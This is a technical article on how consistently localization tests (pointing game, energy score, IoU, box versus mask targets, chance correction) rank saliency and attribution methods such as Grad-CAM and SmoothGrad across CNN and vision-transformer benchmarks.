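# How consistently attribution methods perform across localization tests

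## How heatmaps are scored against a target region

An attribution method explains one output of a trained neural network by giving each part of the input a number for its importance to that output. For an image classifier, the output is usually the score of a single class. In their survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define an attribution method as a function from a model and an input with *d* features to a vector of *d* importance scores. For an image, the scores form an array that researchers usually display as a colour overlay on the picture, so the array is commonly called an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap.

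No one knows the correct heatmap for a real network. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that only one prediction constrains the *d* unknown scores, so infinitely many score vectors fit, and no rigorous definition of importance singles one out. Many methods therefore coexist, and they can produce quite different maps for the same image. A localization test is one way to choose between them. The tester takes images in which the position of the relevant object is known, treats that position as the target region, and scores each map by how well it agrees with the target. Each method gets one overall score, so the methods can be ranked. But the ranking is of little use if it changes when the tester outlines the object instead of drawing a rectangle around it, or scores the whole map instead of its brightest point.

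A localization score also doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the network used. The survey gives the example of a network that labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow in the background. A map that highlights the husky passes the localization test, although the snow drove the decision. Han and Kim (2026) make the same point more generally in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, which studies networks that estimate from ultrasound video how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They write that the score compares a map with an annotation, and that neither involves the model.

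### Four families of methods

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 methods into four families, a convenient division because each family tends to produce maps with a recognisable look.

Gradient and other backpropagation methods work backward through the network from the class score to measure how strongly the score responds to each pixel. Saliency, the simplest, takes the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, Integrated Gradients accumulates derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image. These maps are fine-grained and often speckled, and most variants give both negative and positive values.

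Class activation maps (CAM) add up the feature maps of a late layer, each weighted by its importance for the class. In Grad-CAM, the most widely used version, the map is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where *A^k* is the *k*-th feature map, α_k is the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature map, averaged over all positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Late layers have few spatial positions, often 7 × 7, so the map is smooth and coarse once someone has enlarged it to the size of the image.

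Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. For example, Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image, and RISE combines the results of many random masks.

Attention-based methods apply only to transformers, and they combine the network's own attention weights across layers to trace how much each image patch feeds into the final decision. Attention Rollout does this with the recursion

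$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

where *A_L* holds the attention weights of layer *L*, averaged over its attention heads, and the identity matrix *I* stands for the connection that skips the layer. Nothing in this formula refers to a class. Attention Rollout thus gives the same map whether one wants an explanation of "cat" or of "dog" in a picture that contains both. A map that does change with the class is class-specific, and some localization tests depend heavily on this property while others hardly register it.

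### The target

Target regions come in four formats. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object, and large photograph collections such as PASCAL VOC supply one for every annotated object. A segmentation mask marks the object's own pixels. A grid cell is one tile in a composite of images from different classes, and the correct tile is the one showing the class being explained. The fourth format, used in synthetic tasks, is a region that the task's designer has made decisive.

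A box always contains some background, and a box around a thin diagonal object contains mostly background. Attribution on that background counts as correct under the box but wrong under a mask of the object. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) scored their method on boxes but wrote that segmentation labels would be more accurate, and left this to future work. Masks also involve choices. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a benchmark of questions about rendered geometric shapes, with one mask for the object in question and another for all objects in the scene. Han and Kim convert an expert's tracing of the heart's left ventricle to a 7 × 7 grid and count a cell as part of the target when more than 20% of its area lies inside the tracing, which makes the effective target somewhat larger than the anatomy.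 The target may be enlarged even in a peak test. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) added a 15-pixel margin around every object so as not to disadvantage coarse maps.

### The scoring rules

The simplest of the rules in common use looks only at the map's highest point. Zhang and colleagues named it the pointing game. The tester finds the maximum of the map for a given class, counts a hit if it lies on an annotated object of that class and a miss otherwise, and computes

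$$\text{pointing game} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The original pointing game computed a score for each object category and then averaged over categories. It used boxes as targets on PASCAL VOC 2007 and masks on COCO, a larger collection with more crowded scenes, so the name "pointing game" doesn't imply one target format. The name also doesn't specify how to treat negative values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) takes absolute values first, so the highest-scoring point can be strong evidence against a class, and it counts a tie as a hit if any of the tied points lies inside the mask.

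Wang and colleagues extended the pointing game in *Score-CAM* from the single highest point to the whole map. Their energy pointing game is the attribution inside the target divided by the total attribution:

$$E(R) = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} A^{+}(p)}{\sum_{p} A^{+}(p)}$$

Here *R* is the target region and *A⁺(p)* is the positive attribution at pixel *p*. *Score-CAM* prints the formula with the same sum in the numerator and denominator, which would always give 1, but its surrounding text makes the meaning clear, and *SS-CAM* (2020) prints the numerator correctly. A map can have its maximum on the object and still get a low energy score if the rest of its attribution spreads over the background.

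Arras and colleagues propose two rules for masks. Relevance mass accuracy is the attribution inside the mask divided by the total attribution. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's *K* highest pixels that fall inside the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask. Like the pointing game, relevance rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels, whereas the energy score also depends on their values. Suppose a map has one pixel of value 3 on the object and one of value 1 off it. Its energy score is 3/4. Squaring the map, as variants of some gradient methods do, raises the score to 9/10 without changing the ranking of the pixels.

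To compute intersection over union (IoU), the tester keeps the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area this region shares with the target by the total area the two cover. The choice of threshold varies a good deal. *READ* (2026), a paper on video models, keeps the top 25% of the map. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a procedure that keeps everything above 20% of the maximum and draws a box around the largest connected piece. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean and tuned the multiple separately for each method. Some papers threshold the map but do not compute IoU. Han and Kim, for example, keep the values above the 70th percentile and report the share of the kept region that falls inside the ventricle, which does not penalize a map for leaving part of the ventricle uncovered.

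IoU penalises a map that highlights only part of an object. Arras and colleagues object to this because a classifier may rely on only that part, in which case a correct map loses marks. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. They tested a plain version of their method and a contrastive version, which subtracts the map for "not this class" and so keeps only the most distinctive parts of an object. With the GoogleNet network on PASCAL VOC, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain version 79.3%. Another test, on ImageNet photographs, required a box drawn around the thresholded map to reach an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. There, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%. The two tests used different photographs as well as different scoring rules, so the comparison isn't clean, but Zhang and colleagues'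 explanation that the second test favours maps covering the whole object is convincing.

### One fraction under three names

The energy pointing game, relevance mass accuracy and the grid pointing game (GridPG) all use the same fraction, *E(R)*, as their score. *R* is a box in the energy pointing game, a mask in relevance mass accuracy and a grid cell in GridPG. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced GridPG as an adaptation of the pointing game, but despite its name, GridPG's score does not depend on where the map peaks. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) uses a single definition of the fraction for both boxes and grids. If GridPG and the energy pointing game treat signs alike, any disagreement between them must therefore come from the target or the images, not the scoring rule.

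A heatmap's score can depend on how the tester handles negative values. For example, if a map has values +3 and −1 inside the target and +1 and −3 outside it, discarding negative values gives a score of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, while using absolute values gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 1 + 3), or 50%. Grad-CAM maps score the same either way because they contain no negative values, but Input×Gradient maps generally do not.

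*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) defines GridPG using only positive values, and the energy score in *READ* does the same. Arras and colleagues require a positive map with one value per pixel, but they find no consensus in the literature on how to produce it. They therefore try ten ways of merging the three colour channels, four of which first discard negative values, and report the best result for each method under each metric. This is generous to every method, but a method's mass accuracy and rank accuracy can then describe differently processed maps. Comparing its place under the two metrics therefore mixes the effect of the metric with the effect of the processing.

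### Chance levels

A map can score well without containing any information. If the target covers 40% of the image, a random point lands inside it 40% of the time, a uniform map places 40% of its energy there, and a random ordering of pixels puts 40% of the top-ranked ones there on average. The chance level for the pointing game, the energy score and relevance rank accuracy is therefore the target's share of the image area. In a grid of *n* × *n* equal cells, that share is 1/*n*², which is 1/4 for the 2 × 2 grids of Rao and colleagues and 1/9 for the 3 × 3 grids in the original GridPG experiments.

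The chance level for intersection over union (IoU) depends on the sizes of both the thresholded region and the target. If the region covers a share *q* of the image, the target covers a share *t*, and the two are unrelated, their overlap is about *qt* and their union about *q* + *t* − *qt*. Dividing the overlap by the union gives a chance IoU of about 0.14 when both shares are one quarter. An IoU of 0.25 is then above chance, while an energy score of 25% on the same target is about what chance would produce.

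Papers often report scores without the chance level needed to interpret them. *Score-CAM* excludes photographs in which the object fills more than half of the frame, and on 500 of the remaining images it reports 63.7% for its own method, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. It doesn't give the average box area for these images, so RISE's score could be better or worse than that of a blank map.

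Area share can also be too weak a baseline. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC with boxes and 27.7% on COCO with masks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a backpropagation method, scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC with one of the three networks, slightly below the centre baseline.

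Han and Kim object to the area share for another reason. The network's architecture gives real attribution maps a spatial structure, such as a coarse grid of cells, and the maps are thresholded before scoring. Han and Kim generated random maps with the same structure, ran them through the same steps, and took the average score as the chance level. This was 0.164 for adult hearts and 0.124 for children's, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. They then report overlap as a multiple of chance, which for one of their networks was 4.20 on adults and 4.71 on children. These two multiples are not on the same scale, because a perfect score would be about 6.1 times chance for adults and 8.1 times for children.

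A correction that fixes both ends of the scale is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

When the score is corrected for chance, an uninformative map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the size of the target. A map that does worse than chance gets a negative score, such as −0.07 for a map with 20% of its energy in the right cell of a 2 × 2 grid, where chance is 25%. Han and Kim note that the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two ways of grouping the same items, makes the same correction, and that it is not standard for attribution maps in medical imaging.

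If all methods face the same chance level, the correction cannot change their order on a given test, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides the results by another. It can change comparisons between tests. In the pointing game with GoogleNet, the contrastive method of Zhang and colleagues beat the plain gradient by 85.1% to 79.3% on PASCAL VOC and by 53.8% to 42.6% on COCO. The raw lead is larger on COCO (11.2 points against 5.8), but with the centre baseline as the chance level, the corrected lead is larger on PASCAL VOC (0.19 against 0.15). The correction is better applied to averages than to individual images. On a photograph where the target fills 90% of the frame, a single miss would score −9, and a handful of such images could decide the ranking.

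### Same winner, same order, same gap

Two tests can agree on a set of methods in three ways: they can rank the same method first, rank all the methods in the same order, or show differences of the same size between methods. These are easy to confuse, and the evidence that a result "holds across metrics" often shows only that the same method came first.

The usual measure of agreement in order is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. For *n* methods without ties it is

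$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *d_i* is the difference between the places of method *i* in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. (Researchers also apply the coefficient to the pixels of two heatmaps, to see whether the maps resemble each other. That is a separate use and has no bearing on whether two tests rank methods alike.)

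Two tests can have a high coefficient and still disagree about the best method. If they rank five methods identically except that the top two trade places, the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If they agree on the best method but rank the other four in reverse order, the sum is 20 and ρ is 0, even though someone choosing only the best method would make the same choice from either test. The coefficient is also coarse when there are few methods. With three methods it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and with two it can only be 1 or −1.

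Two scoring rules can rank methods in the same order but give different gaps between them. *G-CAME* (2023) compares its method for explaining object detectors with an earlier one, D-RISE, under two rules that use boxes as the target. The heatmap's highest point fell inside the correct box in 98% of cases for G-CAME and 86% for D-RISE. The share of the heatmap's energy inside the box was more than 65% for G-CAME and 18.4% for D-RISE. G-CAME leads by 12 percentage points under the first rule and by more than 46 under the second, so D-RISE looks like a close competitor only under the first. Correcting for chance by the area of the boxes would not equalize the gaps, because both rules would have the same chance level and the correction would multiply both gaps by the same factor.

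### A constructed example with two methods

The numbers in the following example are invented to show how two methods can swap ranks between tests even when no test contains an error. Method A produces a smooth map that is not class-specific and broadly highlights whatever objects are present. Method B is class-specific and follows the object's outline, with some scattered noise elsewhere and its single brightest pixel just outside the outline. The first four tests use a photograph of one object, and the last uses a 2 × 2 grid.

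| Test | Method A | Method B | Better | What the test rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, box | hit | hit | tie | a peak somewhere near the object |
| Pointing game, mask | hit | miss | A | a peak on the object itself |
| Energy, box | 90% | 75% | A | little attribution far from the object |
| Energy, mask | 50% | 70% | B | attribution that follows the object's shape |
| Energy, grid cell (GridPG) | 25% | 60% | B | attribution that changes with the class |

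Method A places 90% of its energy inside the box but only 50% inside the mask, because its heatmap spreads into the corners of the box, which the box test counts as correct. Method B loses only 5 points between the box and the mask, but a quarter of its energy is noise outside the box, and it fails the mask pointing game because its highest-scoring pixel falls outside the mask. On the grid, Method A highlights all four objects about equally and scores exactly at chance. The box test could not reveal this problem because a photograph with one object has no wrong object to highlight.

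Suppose also that the box covers 40% of the photograph and the mask covers 20%. After correction for chance, Method A scores 0.83 on box energy and Method B scores 0.58. On mask energy, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.63. A's raw lead on the box was 15 points and B's raw lead on the mask was 20 points, but both corrected leads are 0.25. On the grid, the corrected scores are 0 for A and 0.47 for B.

The four tests on the photograph combine two target formats with two scoring rules, so we can tell what caused each reversal. A win for A becomes a win for B when the target changes from box to mask under the energy rule, and also when the rule changes from peak to energy on the mask. Someone who ran only the box pointing game and the mask energy test would see a tie become a win for B, without knowing whether the target or the rule was responsible. Nishankar and colleagues use this pair of tests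 in their benchmark. They report that CAM methods get the highest box scores on convolutional networks and most transformers, and that the mask evaluation shows these gains are largely saturation of the box metric. That may well be right, but separating the effect of the box from the effect of the peak requires a mask pointing game or a box energy score on the same maps.

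## Boxes and masks as targets in ordinary photographs

The two best-documented comparisons of boxes and masks both change something besides the target format. In the original pointing game, Zhang and colleagues applied the same scoring rule to both formats but used different photographs. Nishankar and colleagues kept the photographs the same in their August 2026 benchmark but changed the scoring rule.

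### Boxes on PASCAL VOC, masks on COCO

Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 test photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 validation photographs from COCO. They gave each method the categories present in each photograph, so it had to point to an object even if the network had failed to recognise it. This kept the network's classification errors out of the score.

A photograph with one large object in the middle is easy for any method, so the paper also reports scores on a "difficult" subset. An image is in the subset for a given category if objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On PASCAL VOC, the centre baseline falls from 69.5% on the full set to 42.6% on the subset. With the GoogleNet network, the plain gradient falls from 79.3% to 61.4%, while the paper's own method, the contrastive version of excitation backprop, falls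 only from 85.1% to 72.3%, so the gap between the two roughly doubles, from 5.8 to 10.9 percentage points.

The subset favours methods that distinguish between classes. Deconvolution, an early backpropagation method, scored 49.4% on it with GoogleNet. The score rose to 67.7% when Zhang and colleagues applied their contrastive subtraction to deconvolution's maps.

Three years later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, released TorchRay, a software library that reimplements the pointing game. The code confirms the two target formats. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.benchmark.datasets*, the function that prepares a PASCAL VOC target fills in the rectangles around all objects of the class, even though its name includes "mask". The COCO function combines the objects' segmentation masks.

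The scoring module, Facebook's *pointing game*, keeps the 15-pixel tolerance and counts a hit if any part of the target lies within that distance of the map's peak. The tolerance matters most for small objects. It enlarges the area that counts as a hit from 900 pixels to about 3,400 for a square object 30 pixels wide, but by only about a third for one 200 pixels wide. It also makes a mask behave more like a box, because a peak just outside the object's outline still counts, so the pointing game is rather insensitive to differences between the two formats.

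Fong and colleagues used the library to compare eight methods on two networks. Their own method, extremal perturbations, searches for the region of a fixed size that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred. Guided backpropagation, like deconvolution, changes the rules by which the gradient passes backward through the network. These are the scores on the full sets, in percent:

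| Method | VGG16, VOC boxes | VGG16, COCO masks | ResNet-50, VOC boxes | ResNet-50, COCO masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.6 | 27.8 | 69.6 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 37.7 | 72.3 | 35.0 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 30.7 | 68.6 | 30.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 39.1 | 77.2 | 42.1 |
| Excitation backprop | 77.1 | 39.8 | 84.4 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 49.7 | 90.7 | 58.5 |
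| RISE | 86.9 | 50.8 | 86.4 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 54.2 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 51.5 | 88.9 | 56.5 |

According to Facebook's *Benchmarking*, the library's documentation, the code closely reproduces earlier results, and for most methods it does. On PASCAL VOC with VGG16, the gradient and both versions of excitation backprop score within 0.3 points of the results that Zhang and colleagues reported. But deconvolution fell from 75.5% in the original paper to 67.5% in the reimplementation, which puts it below the centre point. That eight-point difference is larger than the gap between most neighbouring scores in the table. Zhang and colleagues used an improved variant of deconvolution and blurred its maps slightly, so a difference in implementation may be responsible.

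Fong and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between the datasets, but one can calculate it from their table. Excluding the centre point, which isn't an attribution method, the correlation between the VOC and COCO columns is 0.90 for VGG16 and 1.00 for ResNet-50. On the difficult subsets, it is 0.89 and 0.95.

These figures are high partly because deconvolution and the plain gradient score far below the other methods on both datasets, and any reasonable test would rank them near the bottom. Among the four best methods for VGG16, the correlation is only 0.4. Extremal perturbations rank first on PASCAL VOC, and Grad-CAM on COCO.

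That change of winner can't be attributed to the masks, because the two tests differ in other ways too. Objects in COCO are much smaller, as the centre point's fall from 69.6% to 27.8% suggests, and there are 80 categories instead of 20. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each dataset, and Fong and colleagues used those networks. For extremal perturbations, Fong and colleagues also chose different region sizes for the two datasets because COCO's objects are smaller.

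The class activation map's results in the original experiments show how hard it is to separate these influences. With GoogleNet, it came second of six methods on PASCAL VOC and fourth on COCO, and the published scores are not enough to determine why. The map is only seven cells across, so it may overshoot an object's outline, which hurts its score when the target is a mask but not when it is a box. Or such a coarse map may have trouble finding small objects, whether the target is a box or a mask.

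Image size alone can also change a score. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reused the TorchRay test on PASCAL VOC and included a version with enlarged photographs. The score for extremal perturbations fell from 88.0% to 86.4% on the full set after the enlargement, and from 77.3% to 71.0% on the difficult subset, with boxes as the targets in both versions.

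The agreement is harder to dismiss than the swaps. The order of methods barely changed even though the datasets differed in many ways, so the target format probably had little effect on the order, unless another effect happened to cancel it out. But this holds only for a peak test with a generous margin, and for networks that were already old when the library appeared. The results are mainly of historical interest, and we can't infer from them how today's transformers would behave or what happens when a test scores the whole map.

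### The same photographs with two tests

Nishankar and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with segmentation masks. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, skipping methods that were incompatible with a network's design. Each map explains the class the network predicted, even when that prediction was wrong, whereas the original pointing game used the true labels.

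The networks differ mainly in how they combine information from different parts of the image. ResNet-50 is convolutional. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer in which every patch can attend to every other patch. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 reduces computation by shrinking part of the attention input, and MaxViT-S attends within local blocks and across a sparse grid covering the whole image. MobileViT mixes convolutions with a transformer. EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention, which replaces the usual softmax to reduce computation.

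For the pointing game, Nishankar and colleagues drew the smallest upright rectangle that contains the whole mask. This box is unusually loose, covering 59% of the image on average, while the mask covers only 18%. If a mask consists of two separate objects, the rectangle also includes everything between them, whereas TorchRay fills in a separate rectangle for each object.

Because the target is so large, many scores are close to the maximum. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods score at least 0.92. Grad-CAM scores 0.98 and SmoothGrad 0.97, a difference of about ten photographs out of 1,000. Grad-CAM reaches 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT. When nearly every peak lands in the box, the test can no longer distinguish a precise map from a vague one, which Nishankar and colleagues call saturation. They rule out a programming error as the cause of the high scores because the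 same code gives scores below chance elsewhere.

They therefore added an energy score with the exact mask as its target. They calculated it for six methods, four based on gradients and two on class activation maps. VarGrad, one of the gradient methods, works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives to weight each position separately.

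Each cell in the table below gives the box pointing score, then the mask energy score, both from Nishankar and colleagues. The correlations in the last row are new calculations from those published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
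| Input×Gradient | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
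| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| Rank correlation between the tests | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The mean of the eight correlations is 0.71. The MaxViT-S column contains no ties, so it is the easiest one to work through:

| Method | Box score | Place | Mask score | Place | Squared difference |
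|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.80 | 2 | 0.43 | 3 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 3 | 0.38 | 4 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 0.68 | 4 | 0.44 | 2 | 4 |
| Saliency | 0.58 | 5 | 0.28 | 6 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.56 | 6 | 0.29 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For six methods, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times (36 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{48}{210} \approx 0.77$$

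Most of the other columns contain ties. Tied methods each get the average of the ranks they span, and the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. On ResNet-50, for example, Grad-CAM and VarGrad tie for first under both tests, so each has rank 1.5 in both lists.

The low correlation for ViT-B/16 is almost entirely due to Grad-CAM++, which ranks last of the six methods on the box test and second on the mask test. The correlation among the other five is 0.87. Grad-CAM++ has a box score of 0.49, which is below chance, but it places 44% of its energy on the object, more than twice what a random map would. A map with a useful overall shape but an isolated peak in the background could produce both scores.

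Such spikes are suspect because, according to Nishankar and colleagues, computing Grad-CAM++ weights under dense global attention involves dividing by a quantity that can pass through zero, which amplifies numerical noise. A rerun of Grad-CAM++ on 100 images with a separate implementation produced 12 constant maps on ViT-B/16 and 78 on MaxViT-S. A constant map can't locate anything, so the Grad-CAM++ scores on these two networks call for caution under either test.

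On MobileViT, all six methods score between 0.88 and 1.00 on the box, so the correlation of 0.32 comes from small differences. If VarGrad's peak had landed in the box on 30 more photographs, raising its score from 0.90 to 0.93, the correlation would have been 0.67.

Grad-CAM fails both tests on EfficientViT-B2, even though the network's final feature map has the usual 7 × 7 layout. It scores 0.55 on the box, where chance is 0.59, and 0.27 on the mask, where chance is 0.18. Corrected for chance, these scores are −0.10 and 0.11, close to what an uninformative map would get. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. In a check on 20 images, they found that the features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B. A Grad-CAM map built from these features still has a sharp peak, but often in the wrong place.

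### How much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the box

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the box test. They note that under the mask test, Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B falls to 0.51, and VarGrad ties or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

The box scores do exaggerate how precise the maps are. About half of the attribution on Swin-B lies off the object, despite a box score of 1.00. None of the six methods scores above 0.60 on the mask with any network. Grad-CAM's lead over VarGrad also shrinks from box to mask on three of the networks where Grad-CAM does best. It drops from 0.29 to 0.12 on Swin-B, from 0.32 to 0.16 on MaxViT-S, and from 0.10 to a tie on MobileViT.

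A map that filled the box evenly and left the rest of the image blank would put roughly 0.18/0.59, or 31%, of its energy on the object. Grad-CAM scores higher, at least 0.51, on the five networks where it does best, so its maps, though coarse, favour the object over the background within the box.

The argument about VarGrad is weaker, because VarGrad already ties or beats Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks under the box test. It wins on PVT-v2 and both EfficientViT networks and ties on ResNet-50. The mask test keeps these results and adds only a tie on MobileViT. Among the six methods, Grad-CAM is first or joint first on the same five networks under both tests, and its average place improves slightly under the mask test, from 2.7 to 2.4. Its rank should have fallen under the mask test if the box had been the reason it was high.

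It is also doubtful that Grad-CAM dominated the box test, although it stands out on particular networks. Averaged over the eight networks, its box score is 0.875 and SmoothGrad's is 0.874. When Nishankar and colleagues tested the rank differences among the eleven methods that run on every network, SmoothGrad had the best average rank but was reliably ahead of only Saliency and Input×Gradient.

SmoothGrad's average rank among the six methods worsens the most, from 2.3 under the box test to 3.7 under the mask test, while VarGrad's improves from 2.9 to 1.8. Both methods start from the same kind of noisy gradients. VarGrad matches or beats SmoothGrad on all eight networks under the mask test, although SmoothGrad matches or beats VarGrad on seven of them under the box test.

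The shape of the target seems unlikely to explain this reversal. VarGrad computes a variance, which squares deviations, and squaring can raise a map's energy score without moving its peak. Consistent with this, the benchmark found VarGrad's maps more concentrated than SmoothGrad's on every network, for example 0.59 against 0.34 on ResNet-50. The change of scoring rule may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between boxes and masks in the benchmark.

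Grad-CAM's fall from 1.00 to 0.51 on Swin-B is ambiguous in the same way. The first figure counts only peaks and the second counts all the attribution, so the score would probably have fallen even if both tests had used the box as the target. Because the box contains the mask, Grad-CAM's energy score on the box must be between 0.51 and 1. A score of 0.95 would mean that most of the fall came from the tighter target, while 0.60 would mean that most came from the scoring rule. The maps already exist, so calculating this score would take little work, and it would do more to explain the fall than testing more networks.

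### What six methods can support

A mean correlation of 0.71 suggests that the tests usually agree on which methods are strong or weak, but the estimate is imprecise. With six methods, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and only ResNet-50, Swin-B and EfficientViT-B2 reach it. By a standard approximation, a single correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.97. Averaging over eight networks helps less than averaging over independent experiments would, because all eight were tested with the same methods and photographs.

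The mask test also covers only six of the benchmark's methods. RISE, LIME and Occlusion, the three perturbation methods in the benchmark, have no mask scores because they take a lot of computation. Occlusion has the best box score on EfficientViT-B1, at 0.96, and LIME is second only to Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. We don't know whether either would rank as high on masks. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are also missing from the mask test, although they are gradient methods.

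How the maps were processed is another source of uncertainty. Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values, then rescaled every map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. Among the six methods, taking absolute values affects Input×Gradient and SmoothGrad, whose maps can contain negative values.

The rescaling doesn't move the peak, but it can change the energy score a great deal. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of them on the object, and a map has the value 2 on the object and 1 everywhere else. The object holds 40 of the 120 units of attribution, or 33%. After the rescaling, the background drops to 0 and the object holds 100%. Real maps are less uniform, but the rescaling can still raise the scores of methods that spread a low level of attribution over the whole image, though not those of methods whose maps already contain zeros.

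SmoothGrad and VarGrad depend on random noise, and the results come from a single random seed. VarGrad is especially volatile on Swin-B, where small changes to the input sometimes changed its map drastically. Another seed could give somewhat different scores there, and it could change the ranking on networks where several methods score nearly the same.

The ranking of methods changes more between networks than between tests. Nishankar and colleagues compared the box-test rankings for every pair of networks and found a mean correlation of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Their mean covers more than the six shared methods, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 agreement between the two tests on the same network. Repeating the calculation with only those six gives 0.28 under the box test and 0.37 under the mask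 test, still far below 0.71.

The older results follow the same pattern. In Fong and colleagues' published scores, switching from PASCAL VOC to COCO gives correlations of 0.90 and 1.00, while switching from VGG16 to ResNet-50 gives 0.76 on PASCAL VOC and 0.86 on COCO. Someone choosing a method for a transformer would therefore do better to consult tests on that transformer, whether they use boxes or masks, than tests that use carefully drawn masks on a different network.

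## Different scoring rules on the same target

Isolating the effect of the scoring rule requires scoring the same maps against the same targets in more than one way. *Playing the network backward* reports such scores for ViT-B/16, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 565 ImageNet-S photographs from 50 classes. Every map explains the photograph's true label, and every localization score uses the object's mask as its target.

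The paper applies three rules: the pointing game, the energy score (which it calls attribution localization), and the share of the map's 1,000 highest pixels that fall inside the mask. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, so the third rule falls between the pointing game, which uses only the highest pixel, and the energy score, which uses the whole map. All three use absolute values. Before computing the energy score, the paper divides each map by its maximum but doesn't shift the lowest value to zero. This rescaling can't change the score, whereas the rescaling in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark can.

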